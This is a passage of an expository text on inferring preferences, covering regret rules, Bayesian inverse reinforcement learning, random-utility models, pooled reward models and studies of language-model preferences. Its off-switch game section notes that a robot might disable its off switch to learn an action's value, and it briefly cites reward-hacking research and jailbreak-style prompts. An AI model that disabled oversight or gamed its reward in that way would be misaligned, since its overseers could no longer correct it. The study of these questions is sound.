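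When a candidate set leaves several options open, an observer can apply the worst-case rule directly to the options and choose the one whose largest regret is smallest. If u₁ and u₂ are now two candidates, one of which is true, the earlier options compare as follows.

| Option | Score under u₁, u₂ | Regret if u₁ is true | Regret if u₂ is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
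| b | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coin flip between a and b | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the observer can't toss a coin, the rule selects c, which E-admissibility excludes because it is never best. Choosing c is reasonable for someone who wants to avoid the worst mistakes, because it is never terrible.

For planning, Lazzati and Metelli measure loss as this regret. In their driving simulation, one policy's advantage over a second ranged from −0.62 to 1.02 across the reward functions that fitted the evidence. The largest possible regret was therefore 0.62 for choosing the first policy and 1.02 for choosing the second, so the rule selects the first, which was in fact better.

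The observer can also use the set to judge how much to trust an estimate. An observer who reports the middle of that range can be wrong by at most 0.82. If even the smallest possible worst-case error is too large, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more evidence or settling for a weaker guarantee.

Worst-case regret compares the gaps under one candidate with the gaps under another, so the candidates need a common scale, which choices usually don't provide. If we multiply u₂ by 10, the worst cases for a, b and c become 10, 1 and 6, and the rule selects b. The rule also ignores how probable each candidate is. And it makes little sense for an agent whose own preference is incomplete, since such an agent has no single true utility by which to measure regret.

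The selection can also depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose x scores (5, 0), y scores (0, 4) and z scores (−1, 8) under two candidates. When only x and y are available, the worst-case regret is 4 for x and 5 for y, so the rule selects x. Adding z raises the best score under the second candidate to 8, and the worst-case regrets become 8 for x, 5 for y and 6 for z. The rule now selects y, so an assistant that follows it will reverse its choice between x and y, just as the friend did.

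## A probability distribution as the output

An observer who can assign probabilities to the candidate preferences can return a probability distribution instead of just the set of candidates. The distribution can represent either the observer's uncertainty about a fixed ranking or variation in the preferences themselves. If an observer reports a 60% probability that x ≻ y, the agent may have one fixed ranking that the observer doesn't know, and the 60% is how likely x ≻ y is given the evidence. Or the observer may know that 60% of a group of people prefer x, or that one person prefers x on 60% of days.

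### Uncertainty and variation

Repeated choices distinguish these meanings. If the friend has a fixed ranking and always takes the better option, the chance of taking x two days running is 60%, because the second choice will match the first. If the friend's taste changes at random each day, the chance is 36%. More data reduce the observer's uncertainty about a fixed preference but don't remove real variation in taste.

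An observer can be uncertain both because it has too little data and because the goal itself is ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separates these two sources when training a program. It measures the first by the disagreement among several neural networks and the second by the disagreement among people who rate the same action.

People also learn about their own tastes, which can look like a change of taste. Pramanik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, gives a condition that separates the two. If someone is learning about a fixed taste and updates by the rules of probability, their current estimate must equal the average estimate they expect to have later. Someone who rates olives 4 out of 10 today but predicts an average rating of 6 next year must expect their taste to change.

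### Updating on noisy choices

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed returning a distribution over reward functions, since behaviour rarely singles out one. The method starts from a *prior*, the probability of each reward function before the observer sees any behaviour. The observer multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed actions under that reward function, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. The method uses the Boltzmann rule for the probability of an action.

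Suppose a friend chooses among x, y and z with β = 1, and the observer considers three candidate utilities equally likely.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities of x, y, z | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Prior | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After x from {x, y} | 39% | 14% | 47% |
| After y from {y, z} | 53% | 23% | 23% |
| After y from {x, y} | 42% | 50% | 8% |

The first choice has a probability of 73% under A, 27% under B and 88% under C. Dividing each by their sum gives the second row of probabilities, and the later rows follow in the same way. The first and third choices contradict each other, so no ranking fits both if the friend never errs. We can still compute the posterior because every candidate allows for mistakes.

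Someone buying a present should choose x, even though the most probable candidate, B, puts y first. The average utility of x over the three candidates is 1.50, against 1.42 for y, because y would be a much worse present than x if the improbable candidate C were true. Ramachandran and Amir prove that averaging also works for whole policies, so an assistant minimises its expected loss by following the best policy for the average reward function. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over the candidates equals its value under their average. Like worst-case regret, averaging needs a common scale, which the assumption that β = 1 supplies here.

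Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly when there are many states. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm instead takes a random walk through reward functions, visiting the more probable ones more often, and averages those it visits. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, it recovered the rewards of agents that had learned their tasks imperfectly, and did so more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm.

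The prior can also include knowledge about the task. If most states probably don't matter, the observer can favour rewards near zero. Ramachandran and Amir tried a prior for adventure games that links the rewards of similar situations. Once the player has picked up the treasure, for example, it no longer matters whether a door is locked, so the situations with the door locked and unlocked should have similar rewards.

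### Why some odds never change

Dividing the posterior probability of preference A by that of B gives

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If A and B predict the same data, the first fraction on the right is 1 for any data the observer could see. The odds between A and B therefore stay at their prior value, however many choices the observer sees. Unlimited data can eliminate preferences outside the identified set, but inside it the posterior is the prior rescaled to add up to 1.

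This can look like learning. Suppose an agent always takes the best option, and the observer's prior gives x ≻ y ≻ z a probability of 18%, x ≻ z ≻ y 2%, and each of the other four rankings 20%. The prior probability that y is better than z is 58%. The agent takes x from {x, y, z}, which eliminates every ranking that doesn't start with x. The two that remain have probabilities of 90% and 10%, so the observer's confidence that y is better than z rises from 58% to 90%.

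Yet the agent has never chosen between y and z, so the 90% comes entirely from the 18-to-2 ratio in the prior. A second observer who started with those two numbers swapped would become 90% confident that z is better after seeing the same choice. Further choices from {x, y, z} would never bring the two observers closer to agreement.

The same dependence can be hidden in a method that returns only one answer. Ramachandran and Amir show that when the observer knows the whole policy and it is optimal, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a prior that peaks sharply at zero. The algorithm's penalty on large rewards, whose weight the observer chooses, acts as that prior.

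Repeating the inference with a very different prior is a better check than testing a model's predictions. If the answer to a question still changes with the prior however much data the observer has, the data don't determine it. *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates reward models that report upper and lower bounds on each reward, partly by whether their stated probabilities match people's actual preferences. Such a test can't expose the problem, because two models that disagree only on something the comparisons can't reveal would get the same result.

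### Random utility

When the distribution describes real variation, economists call the model *random utility*. Each choice follows a ranking drawn from the distribution, so the probability that x is chosen from a menu is the probability of drawing a ranking that puts x above everything else on the menu. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes an individual reading, in which one person's preference varies with an unobserved state, from a population reading, in which different people have different preferences.

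The most common version in machine learning is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one score and applies the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 to each pair. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each option's utility produces the same probabilities. If x wins 73% of comparisons, that could therefore mean that one person sometimes makes mistakes or that 73% of people really prefer x. Normally distributed noise gives Thurstone's model instead, as Benavoli notes.

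According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the data determine the scores up to an added constant only if chains of wins connect every pair of options in both directions. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, adding 5 to every poem's score changes no prediction about those comparisons, so how poems rank against recipes depends on the prior.

A model with one score per option is easy to fit, but it restricts the behaviour it allows. *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) mentions a well-known problem with red and blue buses. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the bus company adds an otherwise identical blue bus, the version of the model for three or more options predicts that a third of commuters will drive and a third will take each bus. But drivers have no reason to switch, so half of commuters should still drive.

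### Two populations that choose alike

Without such restrictions, even complete choice frequencies may not determine the distribution. Turansick gives an example from Peter Fishburn with four options, where abcd stands for a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d.

- In population 1, half the people have the ranking abcd and half have badc.
- In population 2, half have abdc and half have bacd.

Everyone in both populations prefers a and b to c and d, so people choose c or d only when the menu includes neither a nor b. If a and b are both available, half the people choose each, and if only one is, everyone chooses it. From {c, d}, half choose each option. The two populations therefore have the same choice frequencies on every menu, although no ranking occurs in both.

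The two populations differ in which preferences occur together. In population 1, the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, while in population 2 they prefer d to c. Suppose a city must adopt one policy from {a, b} and one from {c, d}, and picks a and c. Half the voters in population 1 get both of their preferred policies and half get neither, while every voter in population 2 gets exactly one.

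Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, show that choice frequencies can allow a wide range of shares for a single ranking. If the population shares of the rankings abcd, badc, abdc and bacd are ¼, ¼, ⅜ and ⅛, the choice frequencies on all menus are consistent with any share of abdc between ¼ and ⅝. The share falls to ¼ if ⅛ of the population moves from abdc to abcd and another ⅛ moves from bacd to badc. In this exchange, two rankings with the same set of top alternatives swap their lower parts. Caradonna and Turansick prove that repeated exchanges of this type can turn any distribution into any other that produces the same frequencies.

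As Turansick explains, the problem can't arise with three or fewer options if the observer sees choices from every menu. If the observer sees only choices between pairs, it can arise with three options. A population split evenly between x ≻ y ≻ z and its reverse chooses 50–50 on every pair, and so does a population split evenly between y ≻ x ≻ z and its reverse. Nobody in the first population would choose y from all three options, while half of the second would.

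An observer can restore a unique answer by restricting which preference rankings are possible. But Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that the share of all rankings such a restriction can allow tends rapidly to zero as the number of options grows.

When the options are lotteries, a natural restriction is to assume that everyone maximises expected utility. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choice frequencies then determine the distribution. For example, with three sums of money, we can set the utility of the largest to 1 and of the smallest to 0, so people differ only in the utility m of the middle one. If everyone chooses between the middle sum and a lottery that pays the largest with probability p and the smallest otherwise, the share who take the lottery is the share with m below p. Varying p therefore reveals the whole distribution of m. Lin shows that the result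 still holds if people also dislike disappointment in a particular way, but fails for some other departures from expected utility. Under one of these, weighted expected utility, the distribution is unique with three sums of money but not with four.

The observer can also record which choices were made by the same person. Asking each voter to choose from both {a, b} and {c, d} distinguishes Fishburn's populations. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) finds that joint choices from a few menus can be enough to identify the distribution if preferences are suitably restricted. This works when tastes differ between people, but if one person's taste changes at random between any two choices, the observer never sees two choices made with the same taste.

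### One reward function for many people

Developers of language models often pool comparisons from many people and fit a single Bradley–Terry score to each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what these scores represent. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't available to the learning program, such as who made the comparison, what mood they were in or which instructions they had.

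They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. Suppose people belong to two groups with these utilities:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
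| Average share of wins | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Option x beats both y and z with 60% of the vote and has by far the highest average utility. But the learned scores put y first, because everyone prefers y to z. Without z in the data, x would come first, so adding z reverses the pooled ranking of x and y, much as the friend's ranking reverses.

Voters can exploit this rule. If the larger group falsely claims to prefer z to y, the average shares of wins become 60% for x, 40% for y and 50% for z, so x comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who train AI systems have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

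The scores rank options by average utility if hidden context acts like well-behaved noise with the same distribution for every option. But no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons. Suppose a college-admissions chatbot can mention a grant for low-income students. Mentioning it has a utility of 10 for the 20% of users who need it and −1 for the others, so the average is 1.2. If the utility were only 3 for those who need it, the average would be −0.2. Users would vote 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant in both cases, so their votes can't distinguish the two. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends this impossibility result to people whose choice probabilities vary smoothly with the difference in reward, provided the learner has no information about who made each comparison.

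### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each option a distribution of scores instead of a single number. One version learns a mean and a variance for each option, and another learns the probability of each of several fixed scores. They stress that the spread represents hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it needn't shrink as the data grow.

One test of the method used comparisons of chatbot responses in which half the judges looked for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and the program was not told which was which. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in scores when the program learned from both types of judgement, compared with 89% when it learned only from helpfulness judgements and 77% when it learned only from harmlessness judgements. The lower figure for the combined data correctly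 indicated that something was missing from the data.

The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced this rate to 20% in the mean-and-variance version and 13% in the other version, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Scoring by the average instead raised the rate to over 30%, so the improvement came from scoring answers by the low end of their distributions.

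A separate distribution for each option still doesn't record who likes what. The method draws the two scores in a comparison independently. In the example with two groups, y scores 1 or 2 and z scores 0 or 1. Independent draws tie at 1 in 24% of cases, so even the correct distributions would predict that z wins 12% of the time if half the ties count as wins for it, although nobody prefers z.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons can't determine the means and variances uniquely, because adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same number, changes no prediction. It resolves this by learning how often each response's score exceeds two fixed thresholds. If scores are normally distributed, and a response scores above 0 for 84% of people and above 1 for 50%, its mean and standard deviation must both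 be 1. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows distributions with several peaks, and finds that such distributions appear more often for responses on which people disagree strongly.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead learn several complete reward functions, each with a weight. For any two responses, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher should match the share of people who prefer it. Because many populations could produce the same comparisons, Halpern and colleagues accept any collection that matches these shares, without claiming that the functions correspond to real groups. Finding a perfect match is NP-hard, but the number of reward functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

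Other methods account for differences between individuals. *PEBS* (2026) adjusts for how each person uses a rating scale, because a pooled model fits an average rater who may not resemble any real person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a new person's reward function from a few of that person's comparisons. These methods need more information about each person, but they avoid treating disagreement between people as noise.

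### The off-switch game

An assistant that is unsure what a person wants may have a reason to let that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good the action is.

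Suppose the action is worth +3 to the human with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human who knows the action's value will allow it only if it is worth +3, so deferring to the human has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

Uncertainty alone would not be enough. If the robot couldn't learn anything more, it could replace the distribution by its average of −0.2 and switch itself off. Deferring is better because the human's decision depends on the true value. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Deferring is strictly best exactly when

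average of π(U)·U > the larger of 0 and the average of U.

If the human makes the right decision with probability r whichever value is true, deferring in the example is worth 1.8r − 2(1 − r). This is positive when r is above 2/3.8, or about 53%. The human has to be more reliable when the robot is more confident that the action is good.

| Chance that the action is worth +3 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Reliability needed |
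|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.2 | 1.8 | 53% |
| 70% | 0.6 | 2.1 | 58% |
| 99% | 2.92 | 2.97 | 98% |

A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring, and loses by it if the human might make the wrong decision. But people may be less likely to make mistakes when more is at stake. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 allows the good action 95% of the time and the bad one 0.7% of the time, so deferring is worth 1.70 in the first case. If the robot's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deferring is best when

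σ² × (average slope of π) > |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The slope measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value. It is zero for someone who presses the switch at random, and deferring to such a person has no advantage.

Making the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies would make it more willing to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that it also makes the robot less useful. If the robot has another way to learn the action's value, it might disable the off switch, learn the value, and then decide whether to act. Whether the robot defers also depends on its model of the human. A robot that thinks people usually choose the opposite of what they want will not defer to them.

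The result concerns uncertainty about the person holding the switch. Suppose instead that the action affects everyone, and the robot knows that 60% of people would gain 3 and 40% would lose 5. The average effect is −0.2 whoever holds the switch. If a randomly selected person decides selfishly, they allow the action 60% of the time, so the expected effect is −0.12 per person. Switching off is better, with an effect of 0, because the person's decision shows only which group they belong to.

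### Converting one output into another

A distribution contains enough information to produce a set, an incomplete ranking or a complete ranking, but the observer has to add a rule for doing so. Different rules give different outputs from the posterior after the three noisy choices, which was 42% for x ≻ y ≻ z, 50% for y ≻ x ≻ z and 8% for x ≻ z ≻ y.

| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Keep every ranking with a probability above zero | All three rankings |
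| Keep the most probable rankings until they total at least 90% | x ≻ y ≻ z and y ≻ x ≻ z |
| Rank a pair only if one option is better with a probability of at least 90% | x and y above z, with x and y unranked |
| Take the most probable ranking | y ≻ x ≻ z |
| Rank by average utility | x ≻ y ≻ z |

The last rule also needs the sizes of the utilities, which a distribution over rankings doesn't contain. Ranking pairs by a threshold can produce a cycle if the threshold is too low. Suppose the rankings x ≻ y ≻ z, y ≻ z ≻ x and z ≻ x ≻ y are equally likely. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each with probability two thirds, so a threshold of 60% produces a cycle. The gap between x and y in the table reflects the observer's doubt, not the friend's indecision.

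None of these conversions can be reversed. The set of three rankings would be the same if their probabilities were 1%, 1% and 98%, and the ranking x ≻ y ≻ z could have been nearly certain or only slightly more probable than the next ranking. An observer who has only the set can assign its members equal probabilities, but that adds a prior that doesn't come from the evidence.

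## Inferring the preferences of language models

An observer can collect evidence from language models, the programs behind chatbots, that no person could supply. The observer can ask a model the same question thousands of times without it remembering earlier answers, change one word at a time, and have the model carry out whichever task it picks. If the developer has published the model's weights, the observer can also read and alter the numbers the network computes as it answers. Here a model's *preference* means a disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether the model feels anything.

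### One utility function from forced choices

The best-known attempt is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. Each model had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

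The input is therefore a set of choice frequencies. The researchers call these stated preferences, because nothing happens as a result of the answer. The output is one utility function per model, in which each outcome x has a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model picks x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

This is Thurstone's random-utility model. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for more capable language models, and in the largest, the chance that preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

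Mazeika and colleagues also report that preferences become more complete as models grow, by which they mean that the models choose more decisively. But forced choices can't show that a preference is complete, since a model that can't compare two outcomes still has to pick one.

Their most widely discussed result is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this rate, which no single answer contains, by fitting a curve a·ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries. Saving ten times as many lives then adds only 0.46 to the utility, so a gap of 0.46 between the countries produces a rate of ten to one. A rate this extreme can therefore result from a utility that barely rises with the number of lives, rather than from a large difference between nationalities.

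### Changing the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o but changed the answers it could give. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, some of the 11 countries scored higher than others, much as in the original study. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair, so every country scored 0.50. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of fitting exchange rates, so they did not test the ten-to-one figure.

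They conclude that the ranking largely results from how the question is asked. A defender of the ranking could reply that developers train models to deny bias, so "No preference" may be the less informative answer. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright. The dispute matters less for forecasting, because the forced choices are the better guide to what a system will do when it must pick between two groups, and the five-point answers are the better guide when it can decline.

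The order of the options has a similar effect. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picks "A" whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as its way of expressing indifference, because GPT-4o reliably picks the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which improved the fit of the utilities across many models. But incomparability would also explain these answers, and only a smaller change, such as a rise to $3,100, could distinguish it from indifference.

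Another way to handle order effects is to estimate them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) adds a constant to the Bradley–Terry model for the effect of being listed first. Estimating the effect and averaging over both orders can give different results from the same answers. Suppose x is better than y by 1 in log-odds and being listed first adds 3. The model then picks x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% when it comes second. Averaging gives x a win rate of 55%, close to indifference, while removing the constant gives 73%. Both methods rank x above y, but the inferred strength of the preference depends on the behavioural model.

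Khan and colleagues found that other superficial changes also affect models' responses. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for a number instead of words. The answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human populations of different countries. In a mock hiring task with pairs of cover letters, having the models explain their reasoning first hardly affected one of six cultural dimensions (an effect size of 0.02) but shifted another by 0.77.

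By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues obtained similar utilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long programming tasks. Both findings can be right. A list of outcomes ranging from an asteroid impact to a free kayak will keep roughly the same order even if many close comparisons flip, whereas survey questions about values are mostly close comparisons.

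### Harder tests of coherence

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this to test whether the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found extends to new cases. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when each is compared with the same statement.

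| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Letting the model reason before answering helped every time, and the middle-sized model did best. The second result conflicts with the claim that coherence grows with scale, although it comes from one family of models. The test is also strict, since a set of seven win rates fails if one of them dips from 0.50 to 0.48. Another model, GPT-5.5, had confirmed the order within each set, so a tested model that disagreed with GPT-5.5 about what counts as an improvement could fail without contradicting itself.

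The low pass rates are compatible with a cycle rate below 1%. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 usually differ widely in value to the agent, so it would have to be very inconsistent to rank them in a cycle. Small inconsistencies show up when the agent compares neighbouring versions of one outcome, because these are close in value.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a model's inferred preferences should take the form of a single ranking. They asked seven models to choose between the items in every pair from each of four 50-item lists, using four wordings and both orders. If a model had one score per item, plus noise of the same kind for every item, then whenever it usually chose x over y and y over z, it would choose x over z at least as often as it chose x over y or y over z. The models broke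 this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed.

That result doesn't rule out the version Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 15, 1 and 1. Then x beats y 60% of the time and y beats z 76% of the time, but x beats z only 69% of the time. But unequal variances can't produce a true cycle, and Chawla and colleagues found at least one. When asked whom a runaway car should kill, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

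They propose that each answer comes from one of several rankings, drawn at random, and find that such a mixture often predicts held-out choices better than a single ranking does. The table shows the effective number of rankings in some of the fitted mixtures. This number is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Which city is larger | Which isotope lasts longer |
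|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |

Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings reflect the conflicting values of the many people whose writing and feedback went into the model. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because OLMo's answers about city populations need more rankings than its moral judgements, and nobody's values determine which city is larger. The same pattern would appear if a model's answers were guesses based on different clues on different occasions. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture put almost all its weight on one ranking, so the inconsistencies there probably have another cause. The individual rankings also depend on the Bradley–Terry form, since pairwise choices alone don't determine them.

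### What models state and what they choose

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, for each of 24 models. They derived one ranking by asking the model which of two values matters more, and the other from its choices between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas. They then varied whether the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

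| Neutral answers allowed | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Never | Varies widely; a correlation of about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only when stating values | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both parts | Near zero or negative for many models |

So the same models appear consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers they are allowed to give. When asked about values in the abstract, every model gave a neutral answer at least 48% of the time if that option was available. Mahajan and colleagues dropped these answers because their method needs a complete ranking of the 16 values. This removes weak comparisons and leaves the firm ones in the second row, but in the third row it can leave too few choices to rank anything. A low correlation in the third row is therefore poor evidence that models act against their values. A method that allowed gaps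 in the ranking would have kept the neutral answers as information.

Those dilemmas are still hypothetical, whereas Wang and colleagues had 20 models from ten developers act on their choices. In one experiment, a model chose the shorter or longer version of a task, such as sorting 20 or 40 words, and then did it. In others, it chose which of two questions to answer or which of two pieces of professional work to begin. The output is again one score per option.

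The models chose short versions more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models. More capable models also had fewer cycles in their choices, as Mazeika and colleagues found for stated choices. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted effect is 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. Pairs of models largely agreed about questions, with a median rank correlation of 0.79, but agreed less about professional work, where the correlation was around 0.5 to 0.6.

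Wang and colleagues call the first of these effects tedium aversion. But a model that picks the shorter list may expect to make more mistakes on the longer one. Its choice could come from a belief about its own accuracy instead of a dislike of sorting, just as Alice's call could come from her belief about Bob's cards.

Developers have also run tests of this type. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic publishes reports called system cards with its new models, and those for Claude 4, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 describe revealed preferences on five features of tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. The results cover only Anthropic's own models.

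In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for their beliefs as well as their decisions. For each medical case, they asked in separate conversations how likely the patient was to have a disease and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From both answers they inferred the relative costs of a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral. Suppose these costs are 4, 1 and 0.5. A rational doctor would then rule out the disease when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. An observer who knows the probabilities can infer the ratios of the costs from these thresholds.

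Yamin and colleagues also asked the models what costs they were using. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the stated costs matched 24% to 28% of its decisions, while the inferred costs matched 82%. For Llama 4 Scout, the stated costs matched 55% to 60% and the inferred costs matched 61%. The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, and a very low cost of deferral is enough to fit those decisions.

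The method models beliefs and costs separately, which the experiments only partly support. When the researchers told a language model which costs to use, they predicted the resulting improvement by changing only the costs, and their predictions correlated with the actual improvement at 0.56. When they supplied accurate probabilities instead, the corresponding correlation was −0.26. The language models had become less willing to defer, as if the probabilities had changed their costs too.

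### Reading preferences from activations

Mazeika and colleagues trained *linear probes*, which estimate utility as a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network (its *activations*). In larger models, the probes came close to the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to choices. So activations seem to add little to a good record of past choices if the circumstances stay the same.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to the choices that two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, made among thousands of tasks. They then trained a probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations for each task. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics absent from its training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A similar probe that used only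 another program's representation of the task's text did worse.

The researchers then instructed Gemma to play other characters. Its usual preferences were a misleading guide to those of an evil character, with a correlation of −0.15. The probe, trained only on the usual preferences but applied to Gemma's activations while it played the character, reached 0.24. For every character tested, the probe predicted preferences better than the usual preferences did. A correlation of 0.24 is still low, and new choices by the evil character would be a better guide than the probe or the usual preferences. The probe also failed to transfer between Qwen and a version that the researchers had trained to be sadistic.

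Altering the activations gives stronger evidence than predicting from them. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Depending on the sign, Gemma's chance of picking the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction had no effect. The intervention did not work on Qwen. The test resembles moving the prize in the corridor robot's list.

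It is less certain that "preference" is the right label for this direction. The probe also gives true statements higher scores than false ones, so it may track something broader, such as approval. Gilg and colleagues found other directions, at right angles to this one, that also predict choices, so neither the choices nor the activations identify a single internal utility.

### What training rewarded

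Developers know something about a model that nobody knows about a person, which is how they trained it. One common method rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If training fully succeeds, the model gives answer y with probability proportional to

π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/λ),

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. An observer with both models can run this backwards, which is inverse reinforcement learning in its simplest form. Suppose training raises answer A from 20% to 60% and lowers answer B from 40% to 30%. A became three times as likely and B three quarters as likely, so A's reward is higher by λ ln 4, or about 1.4λ. An unknown constant remains for each prompt, so the observer can't compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. Real training also stops short of the optimum.

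Even a perfect reconstruction would describe what the developer rewarded, and Mazeika and colleagues warn against equating this with the model's own values. Wang and colleagues note that models avoid tedious work even though developers often reward them for it. They take this as a sign that some preferences arise without anyone training for them, although a reward for brief or accurate answers might also lead models to avoid such work.

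Training a model to have particular preferences also provides a test in which the right answer is known. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the new preferences carried over to questions the model had not seen. But those questions had the same forced-choice format, so the result doesn't show that the new preferences affected anything else the model does.

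### Real preferences or a product of the method

Mazeika and colleagues conclude from their results that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Their main argument is that the answers could have been inconsistent, since each came from a separate conversation, and that the fitting procedure would not have made random answers predictable.

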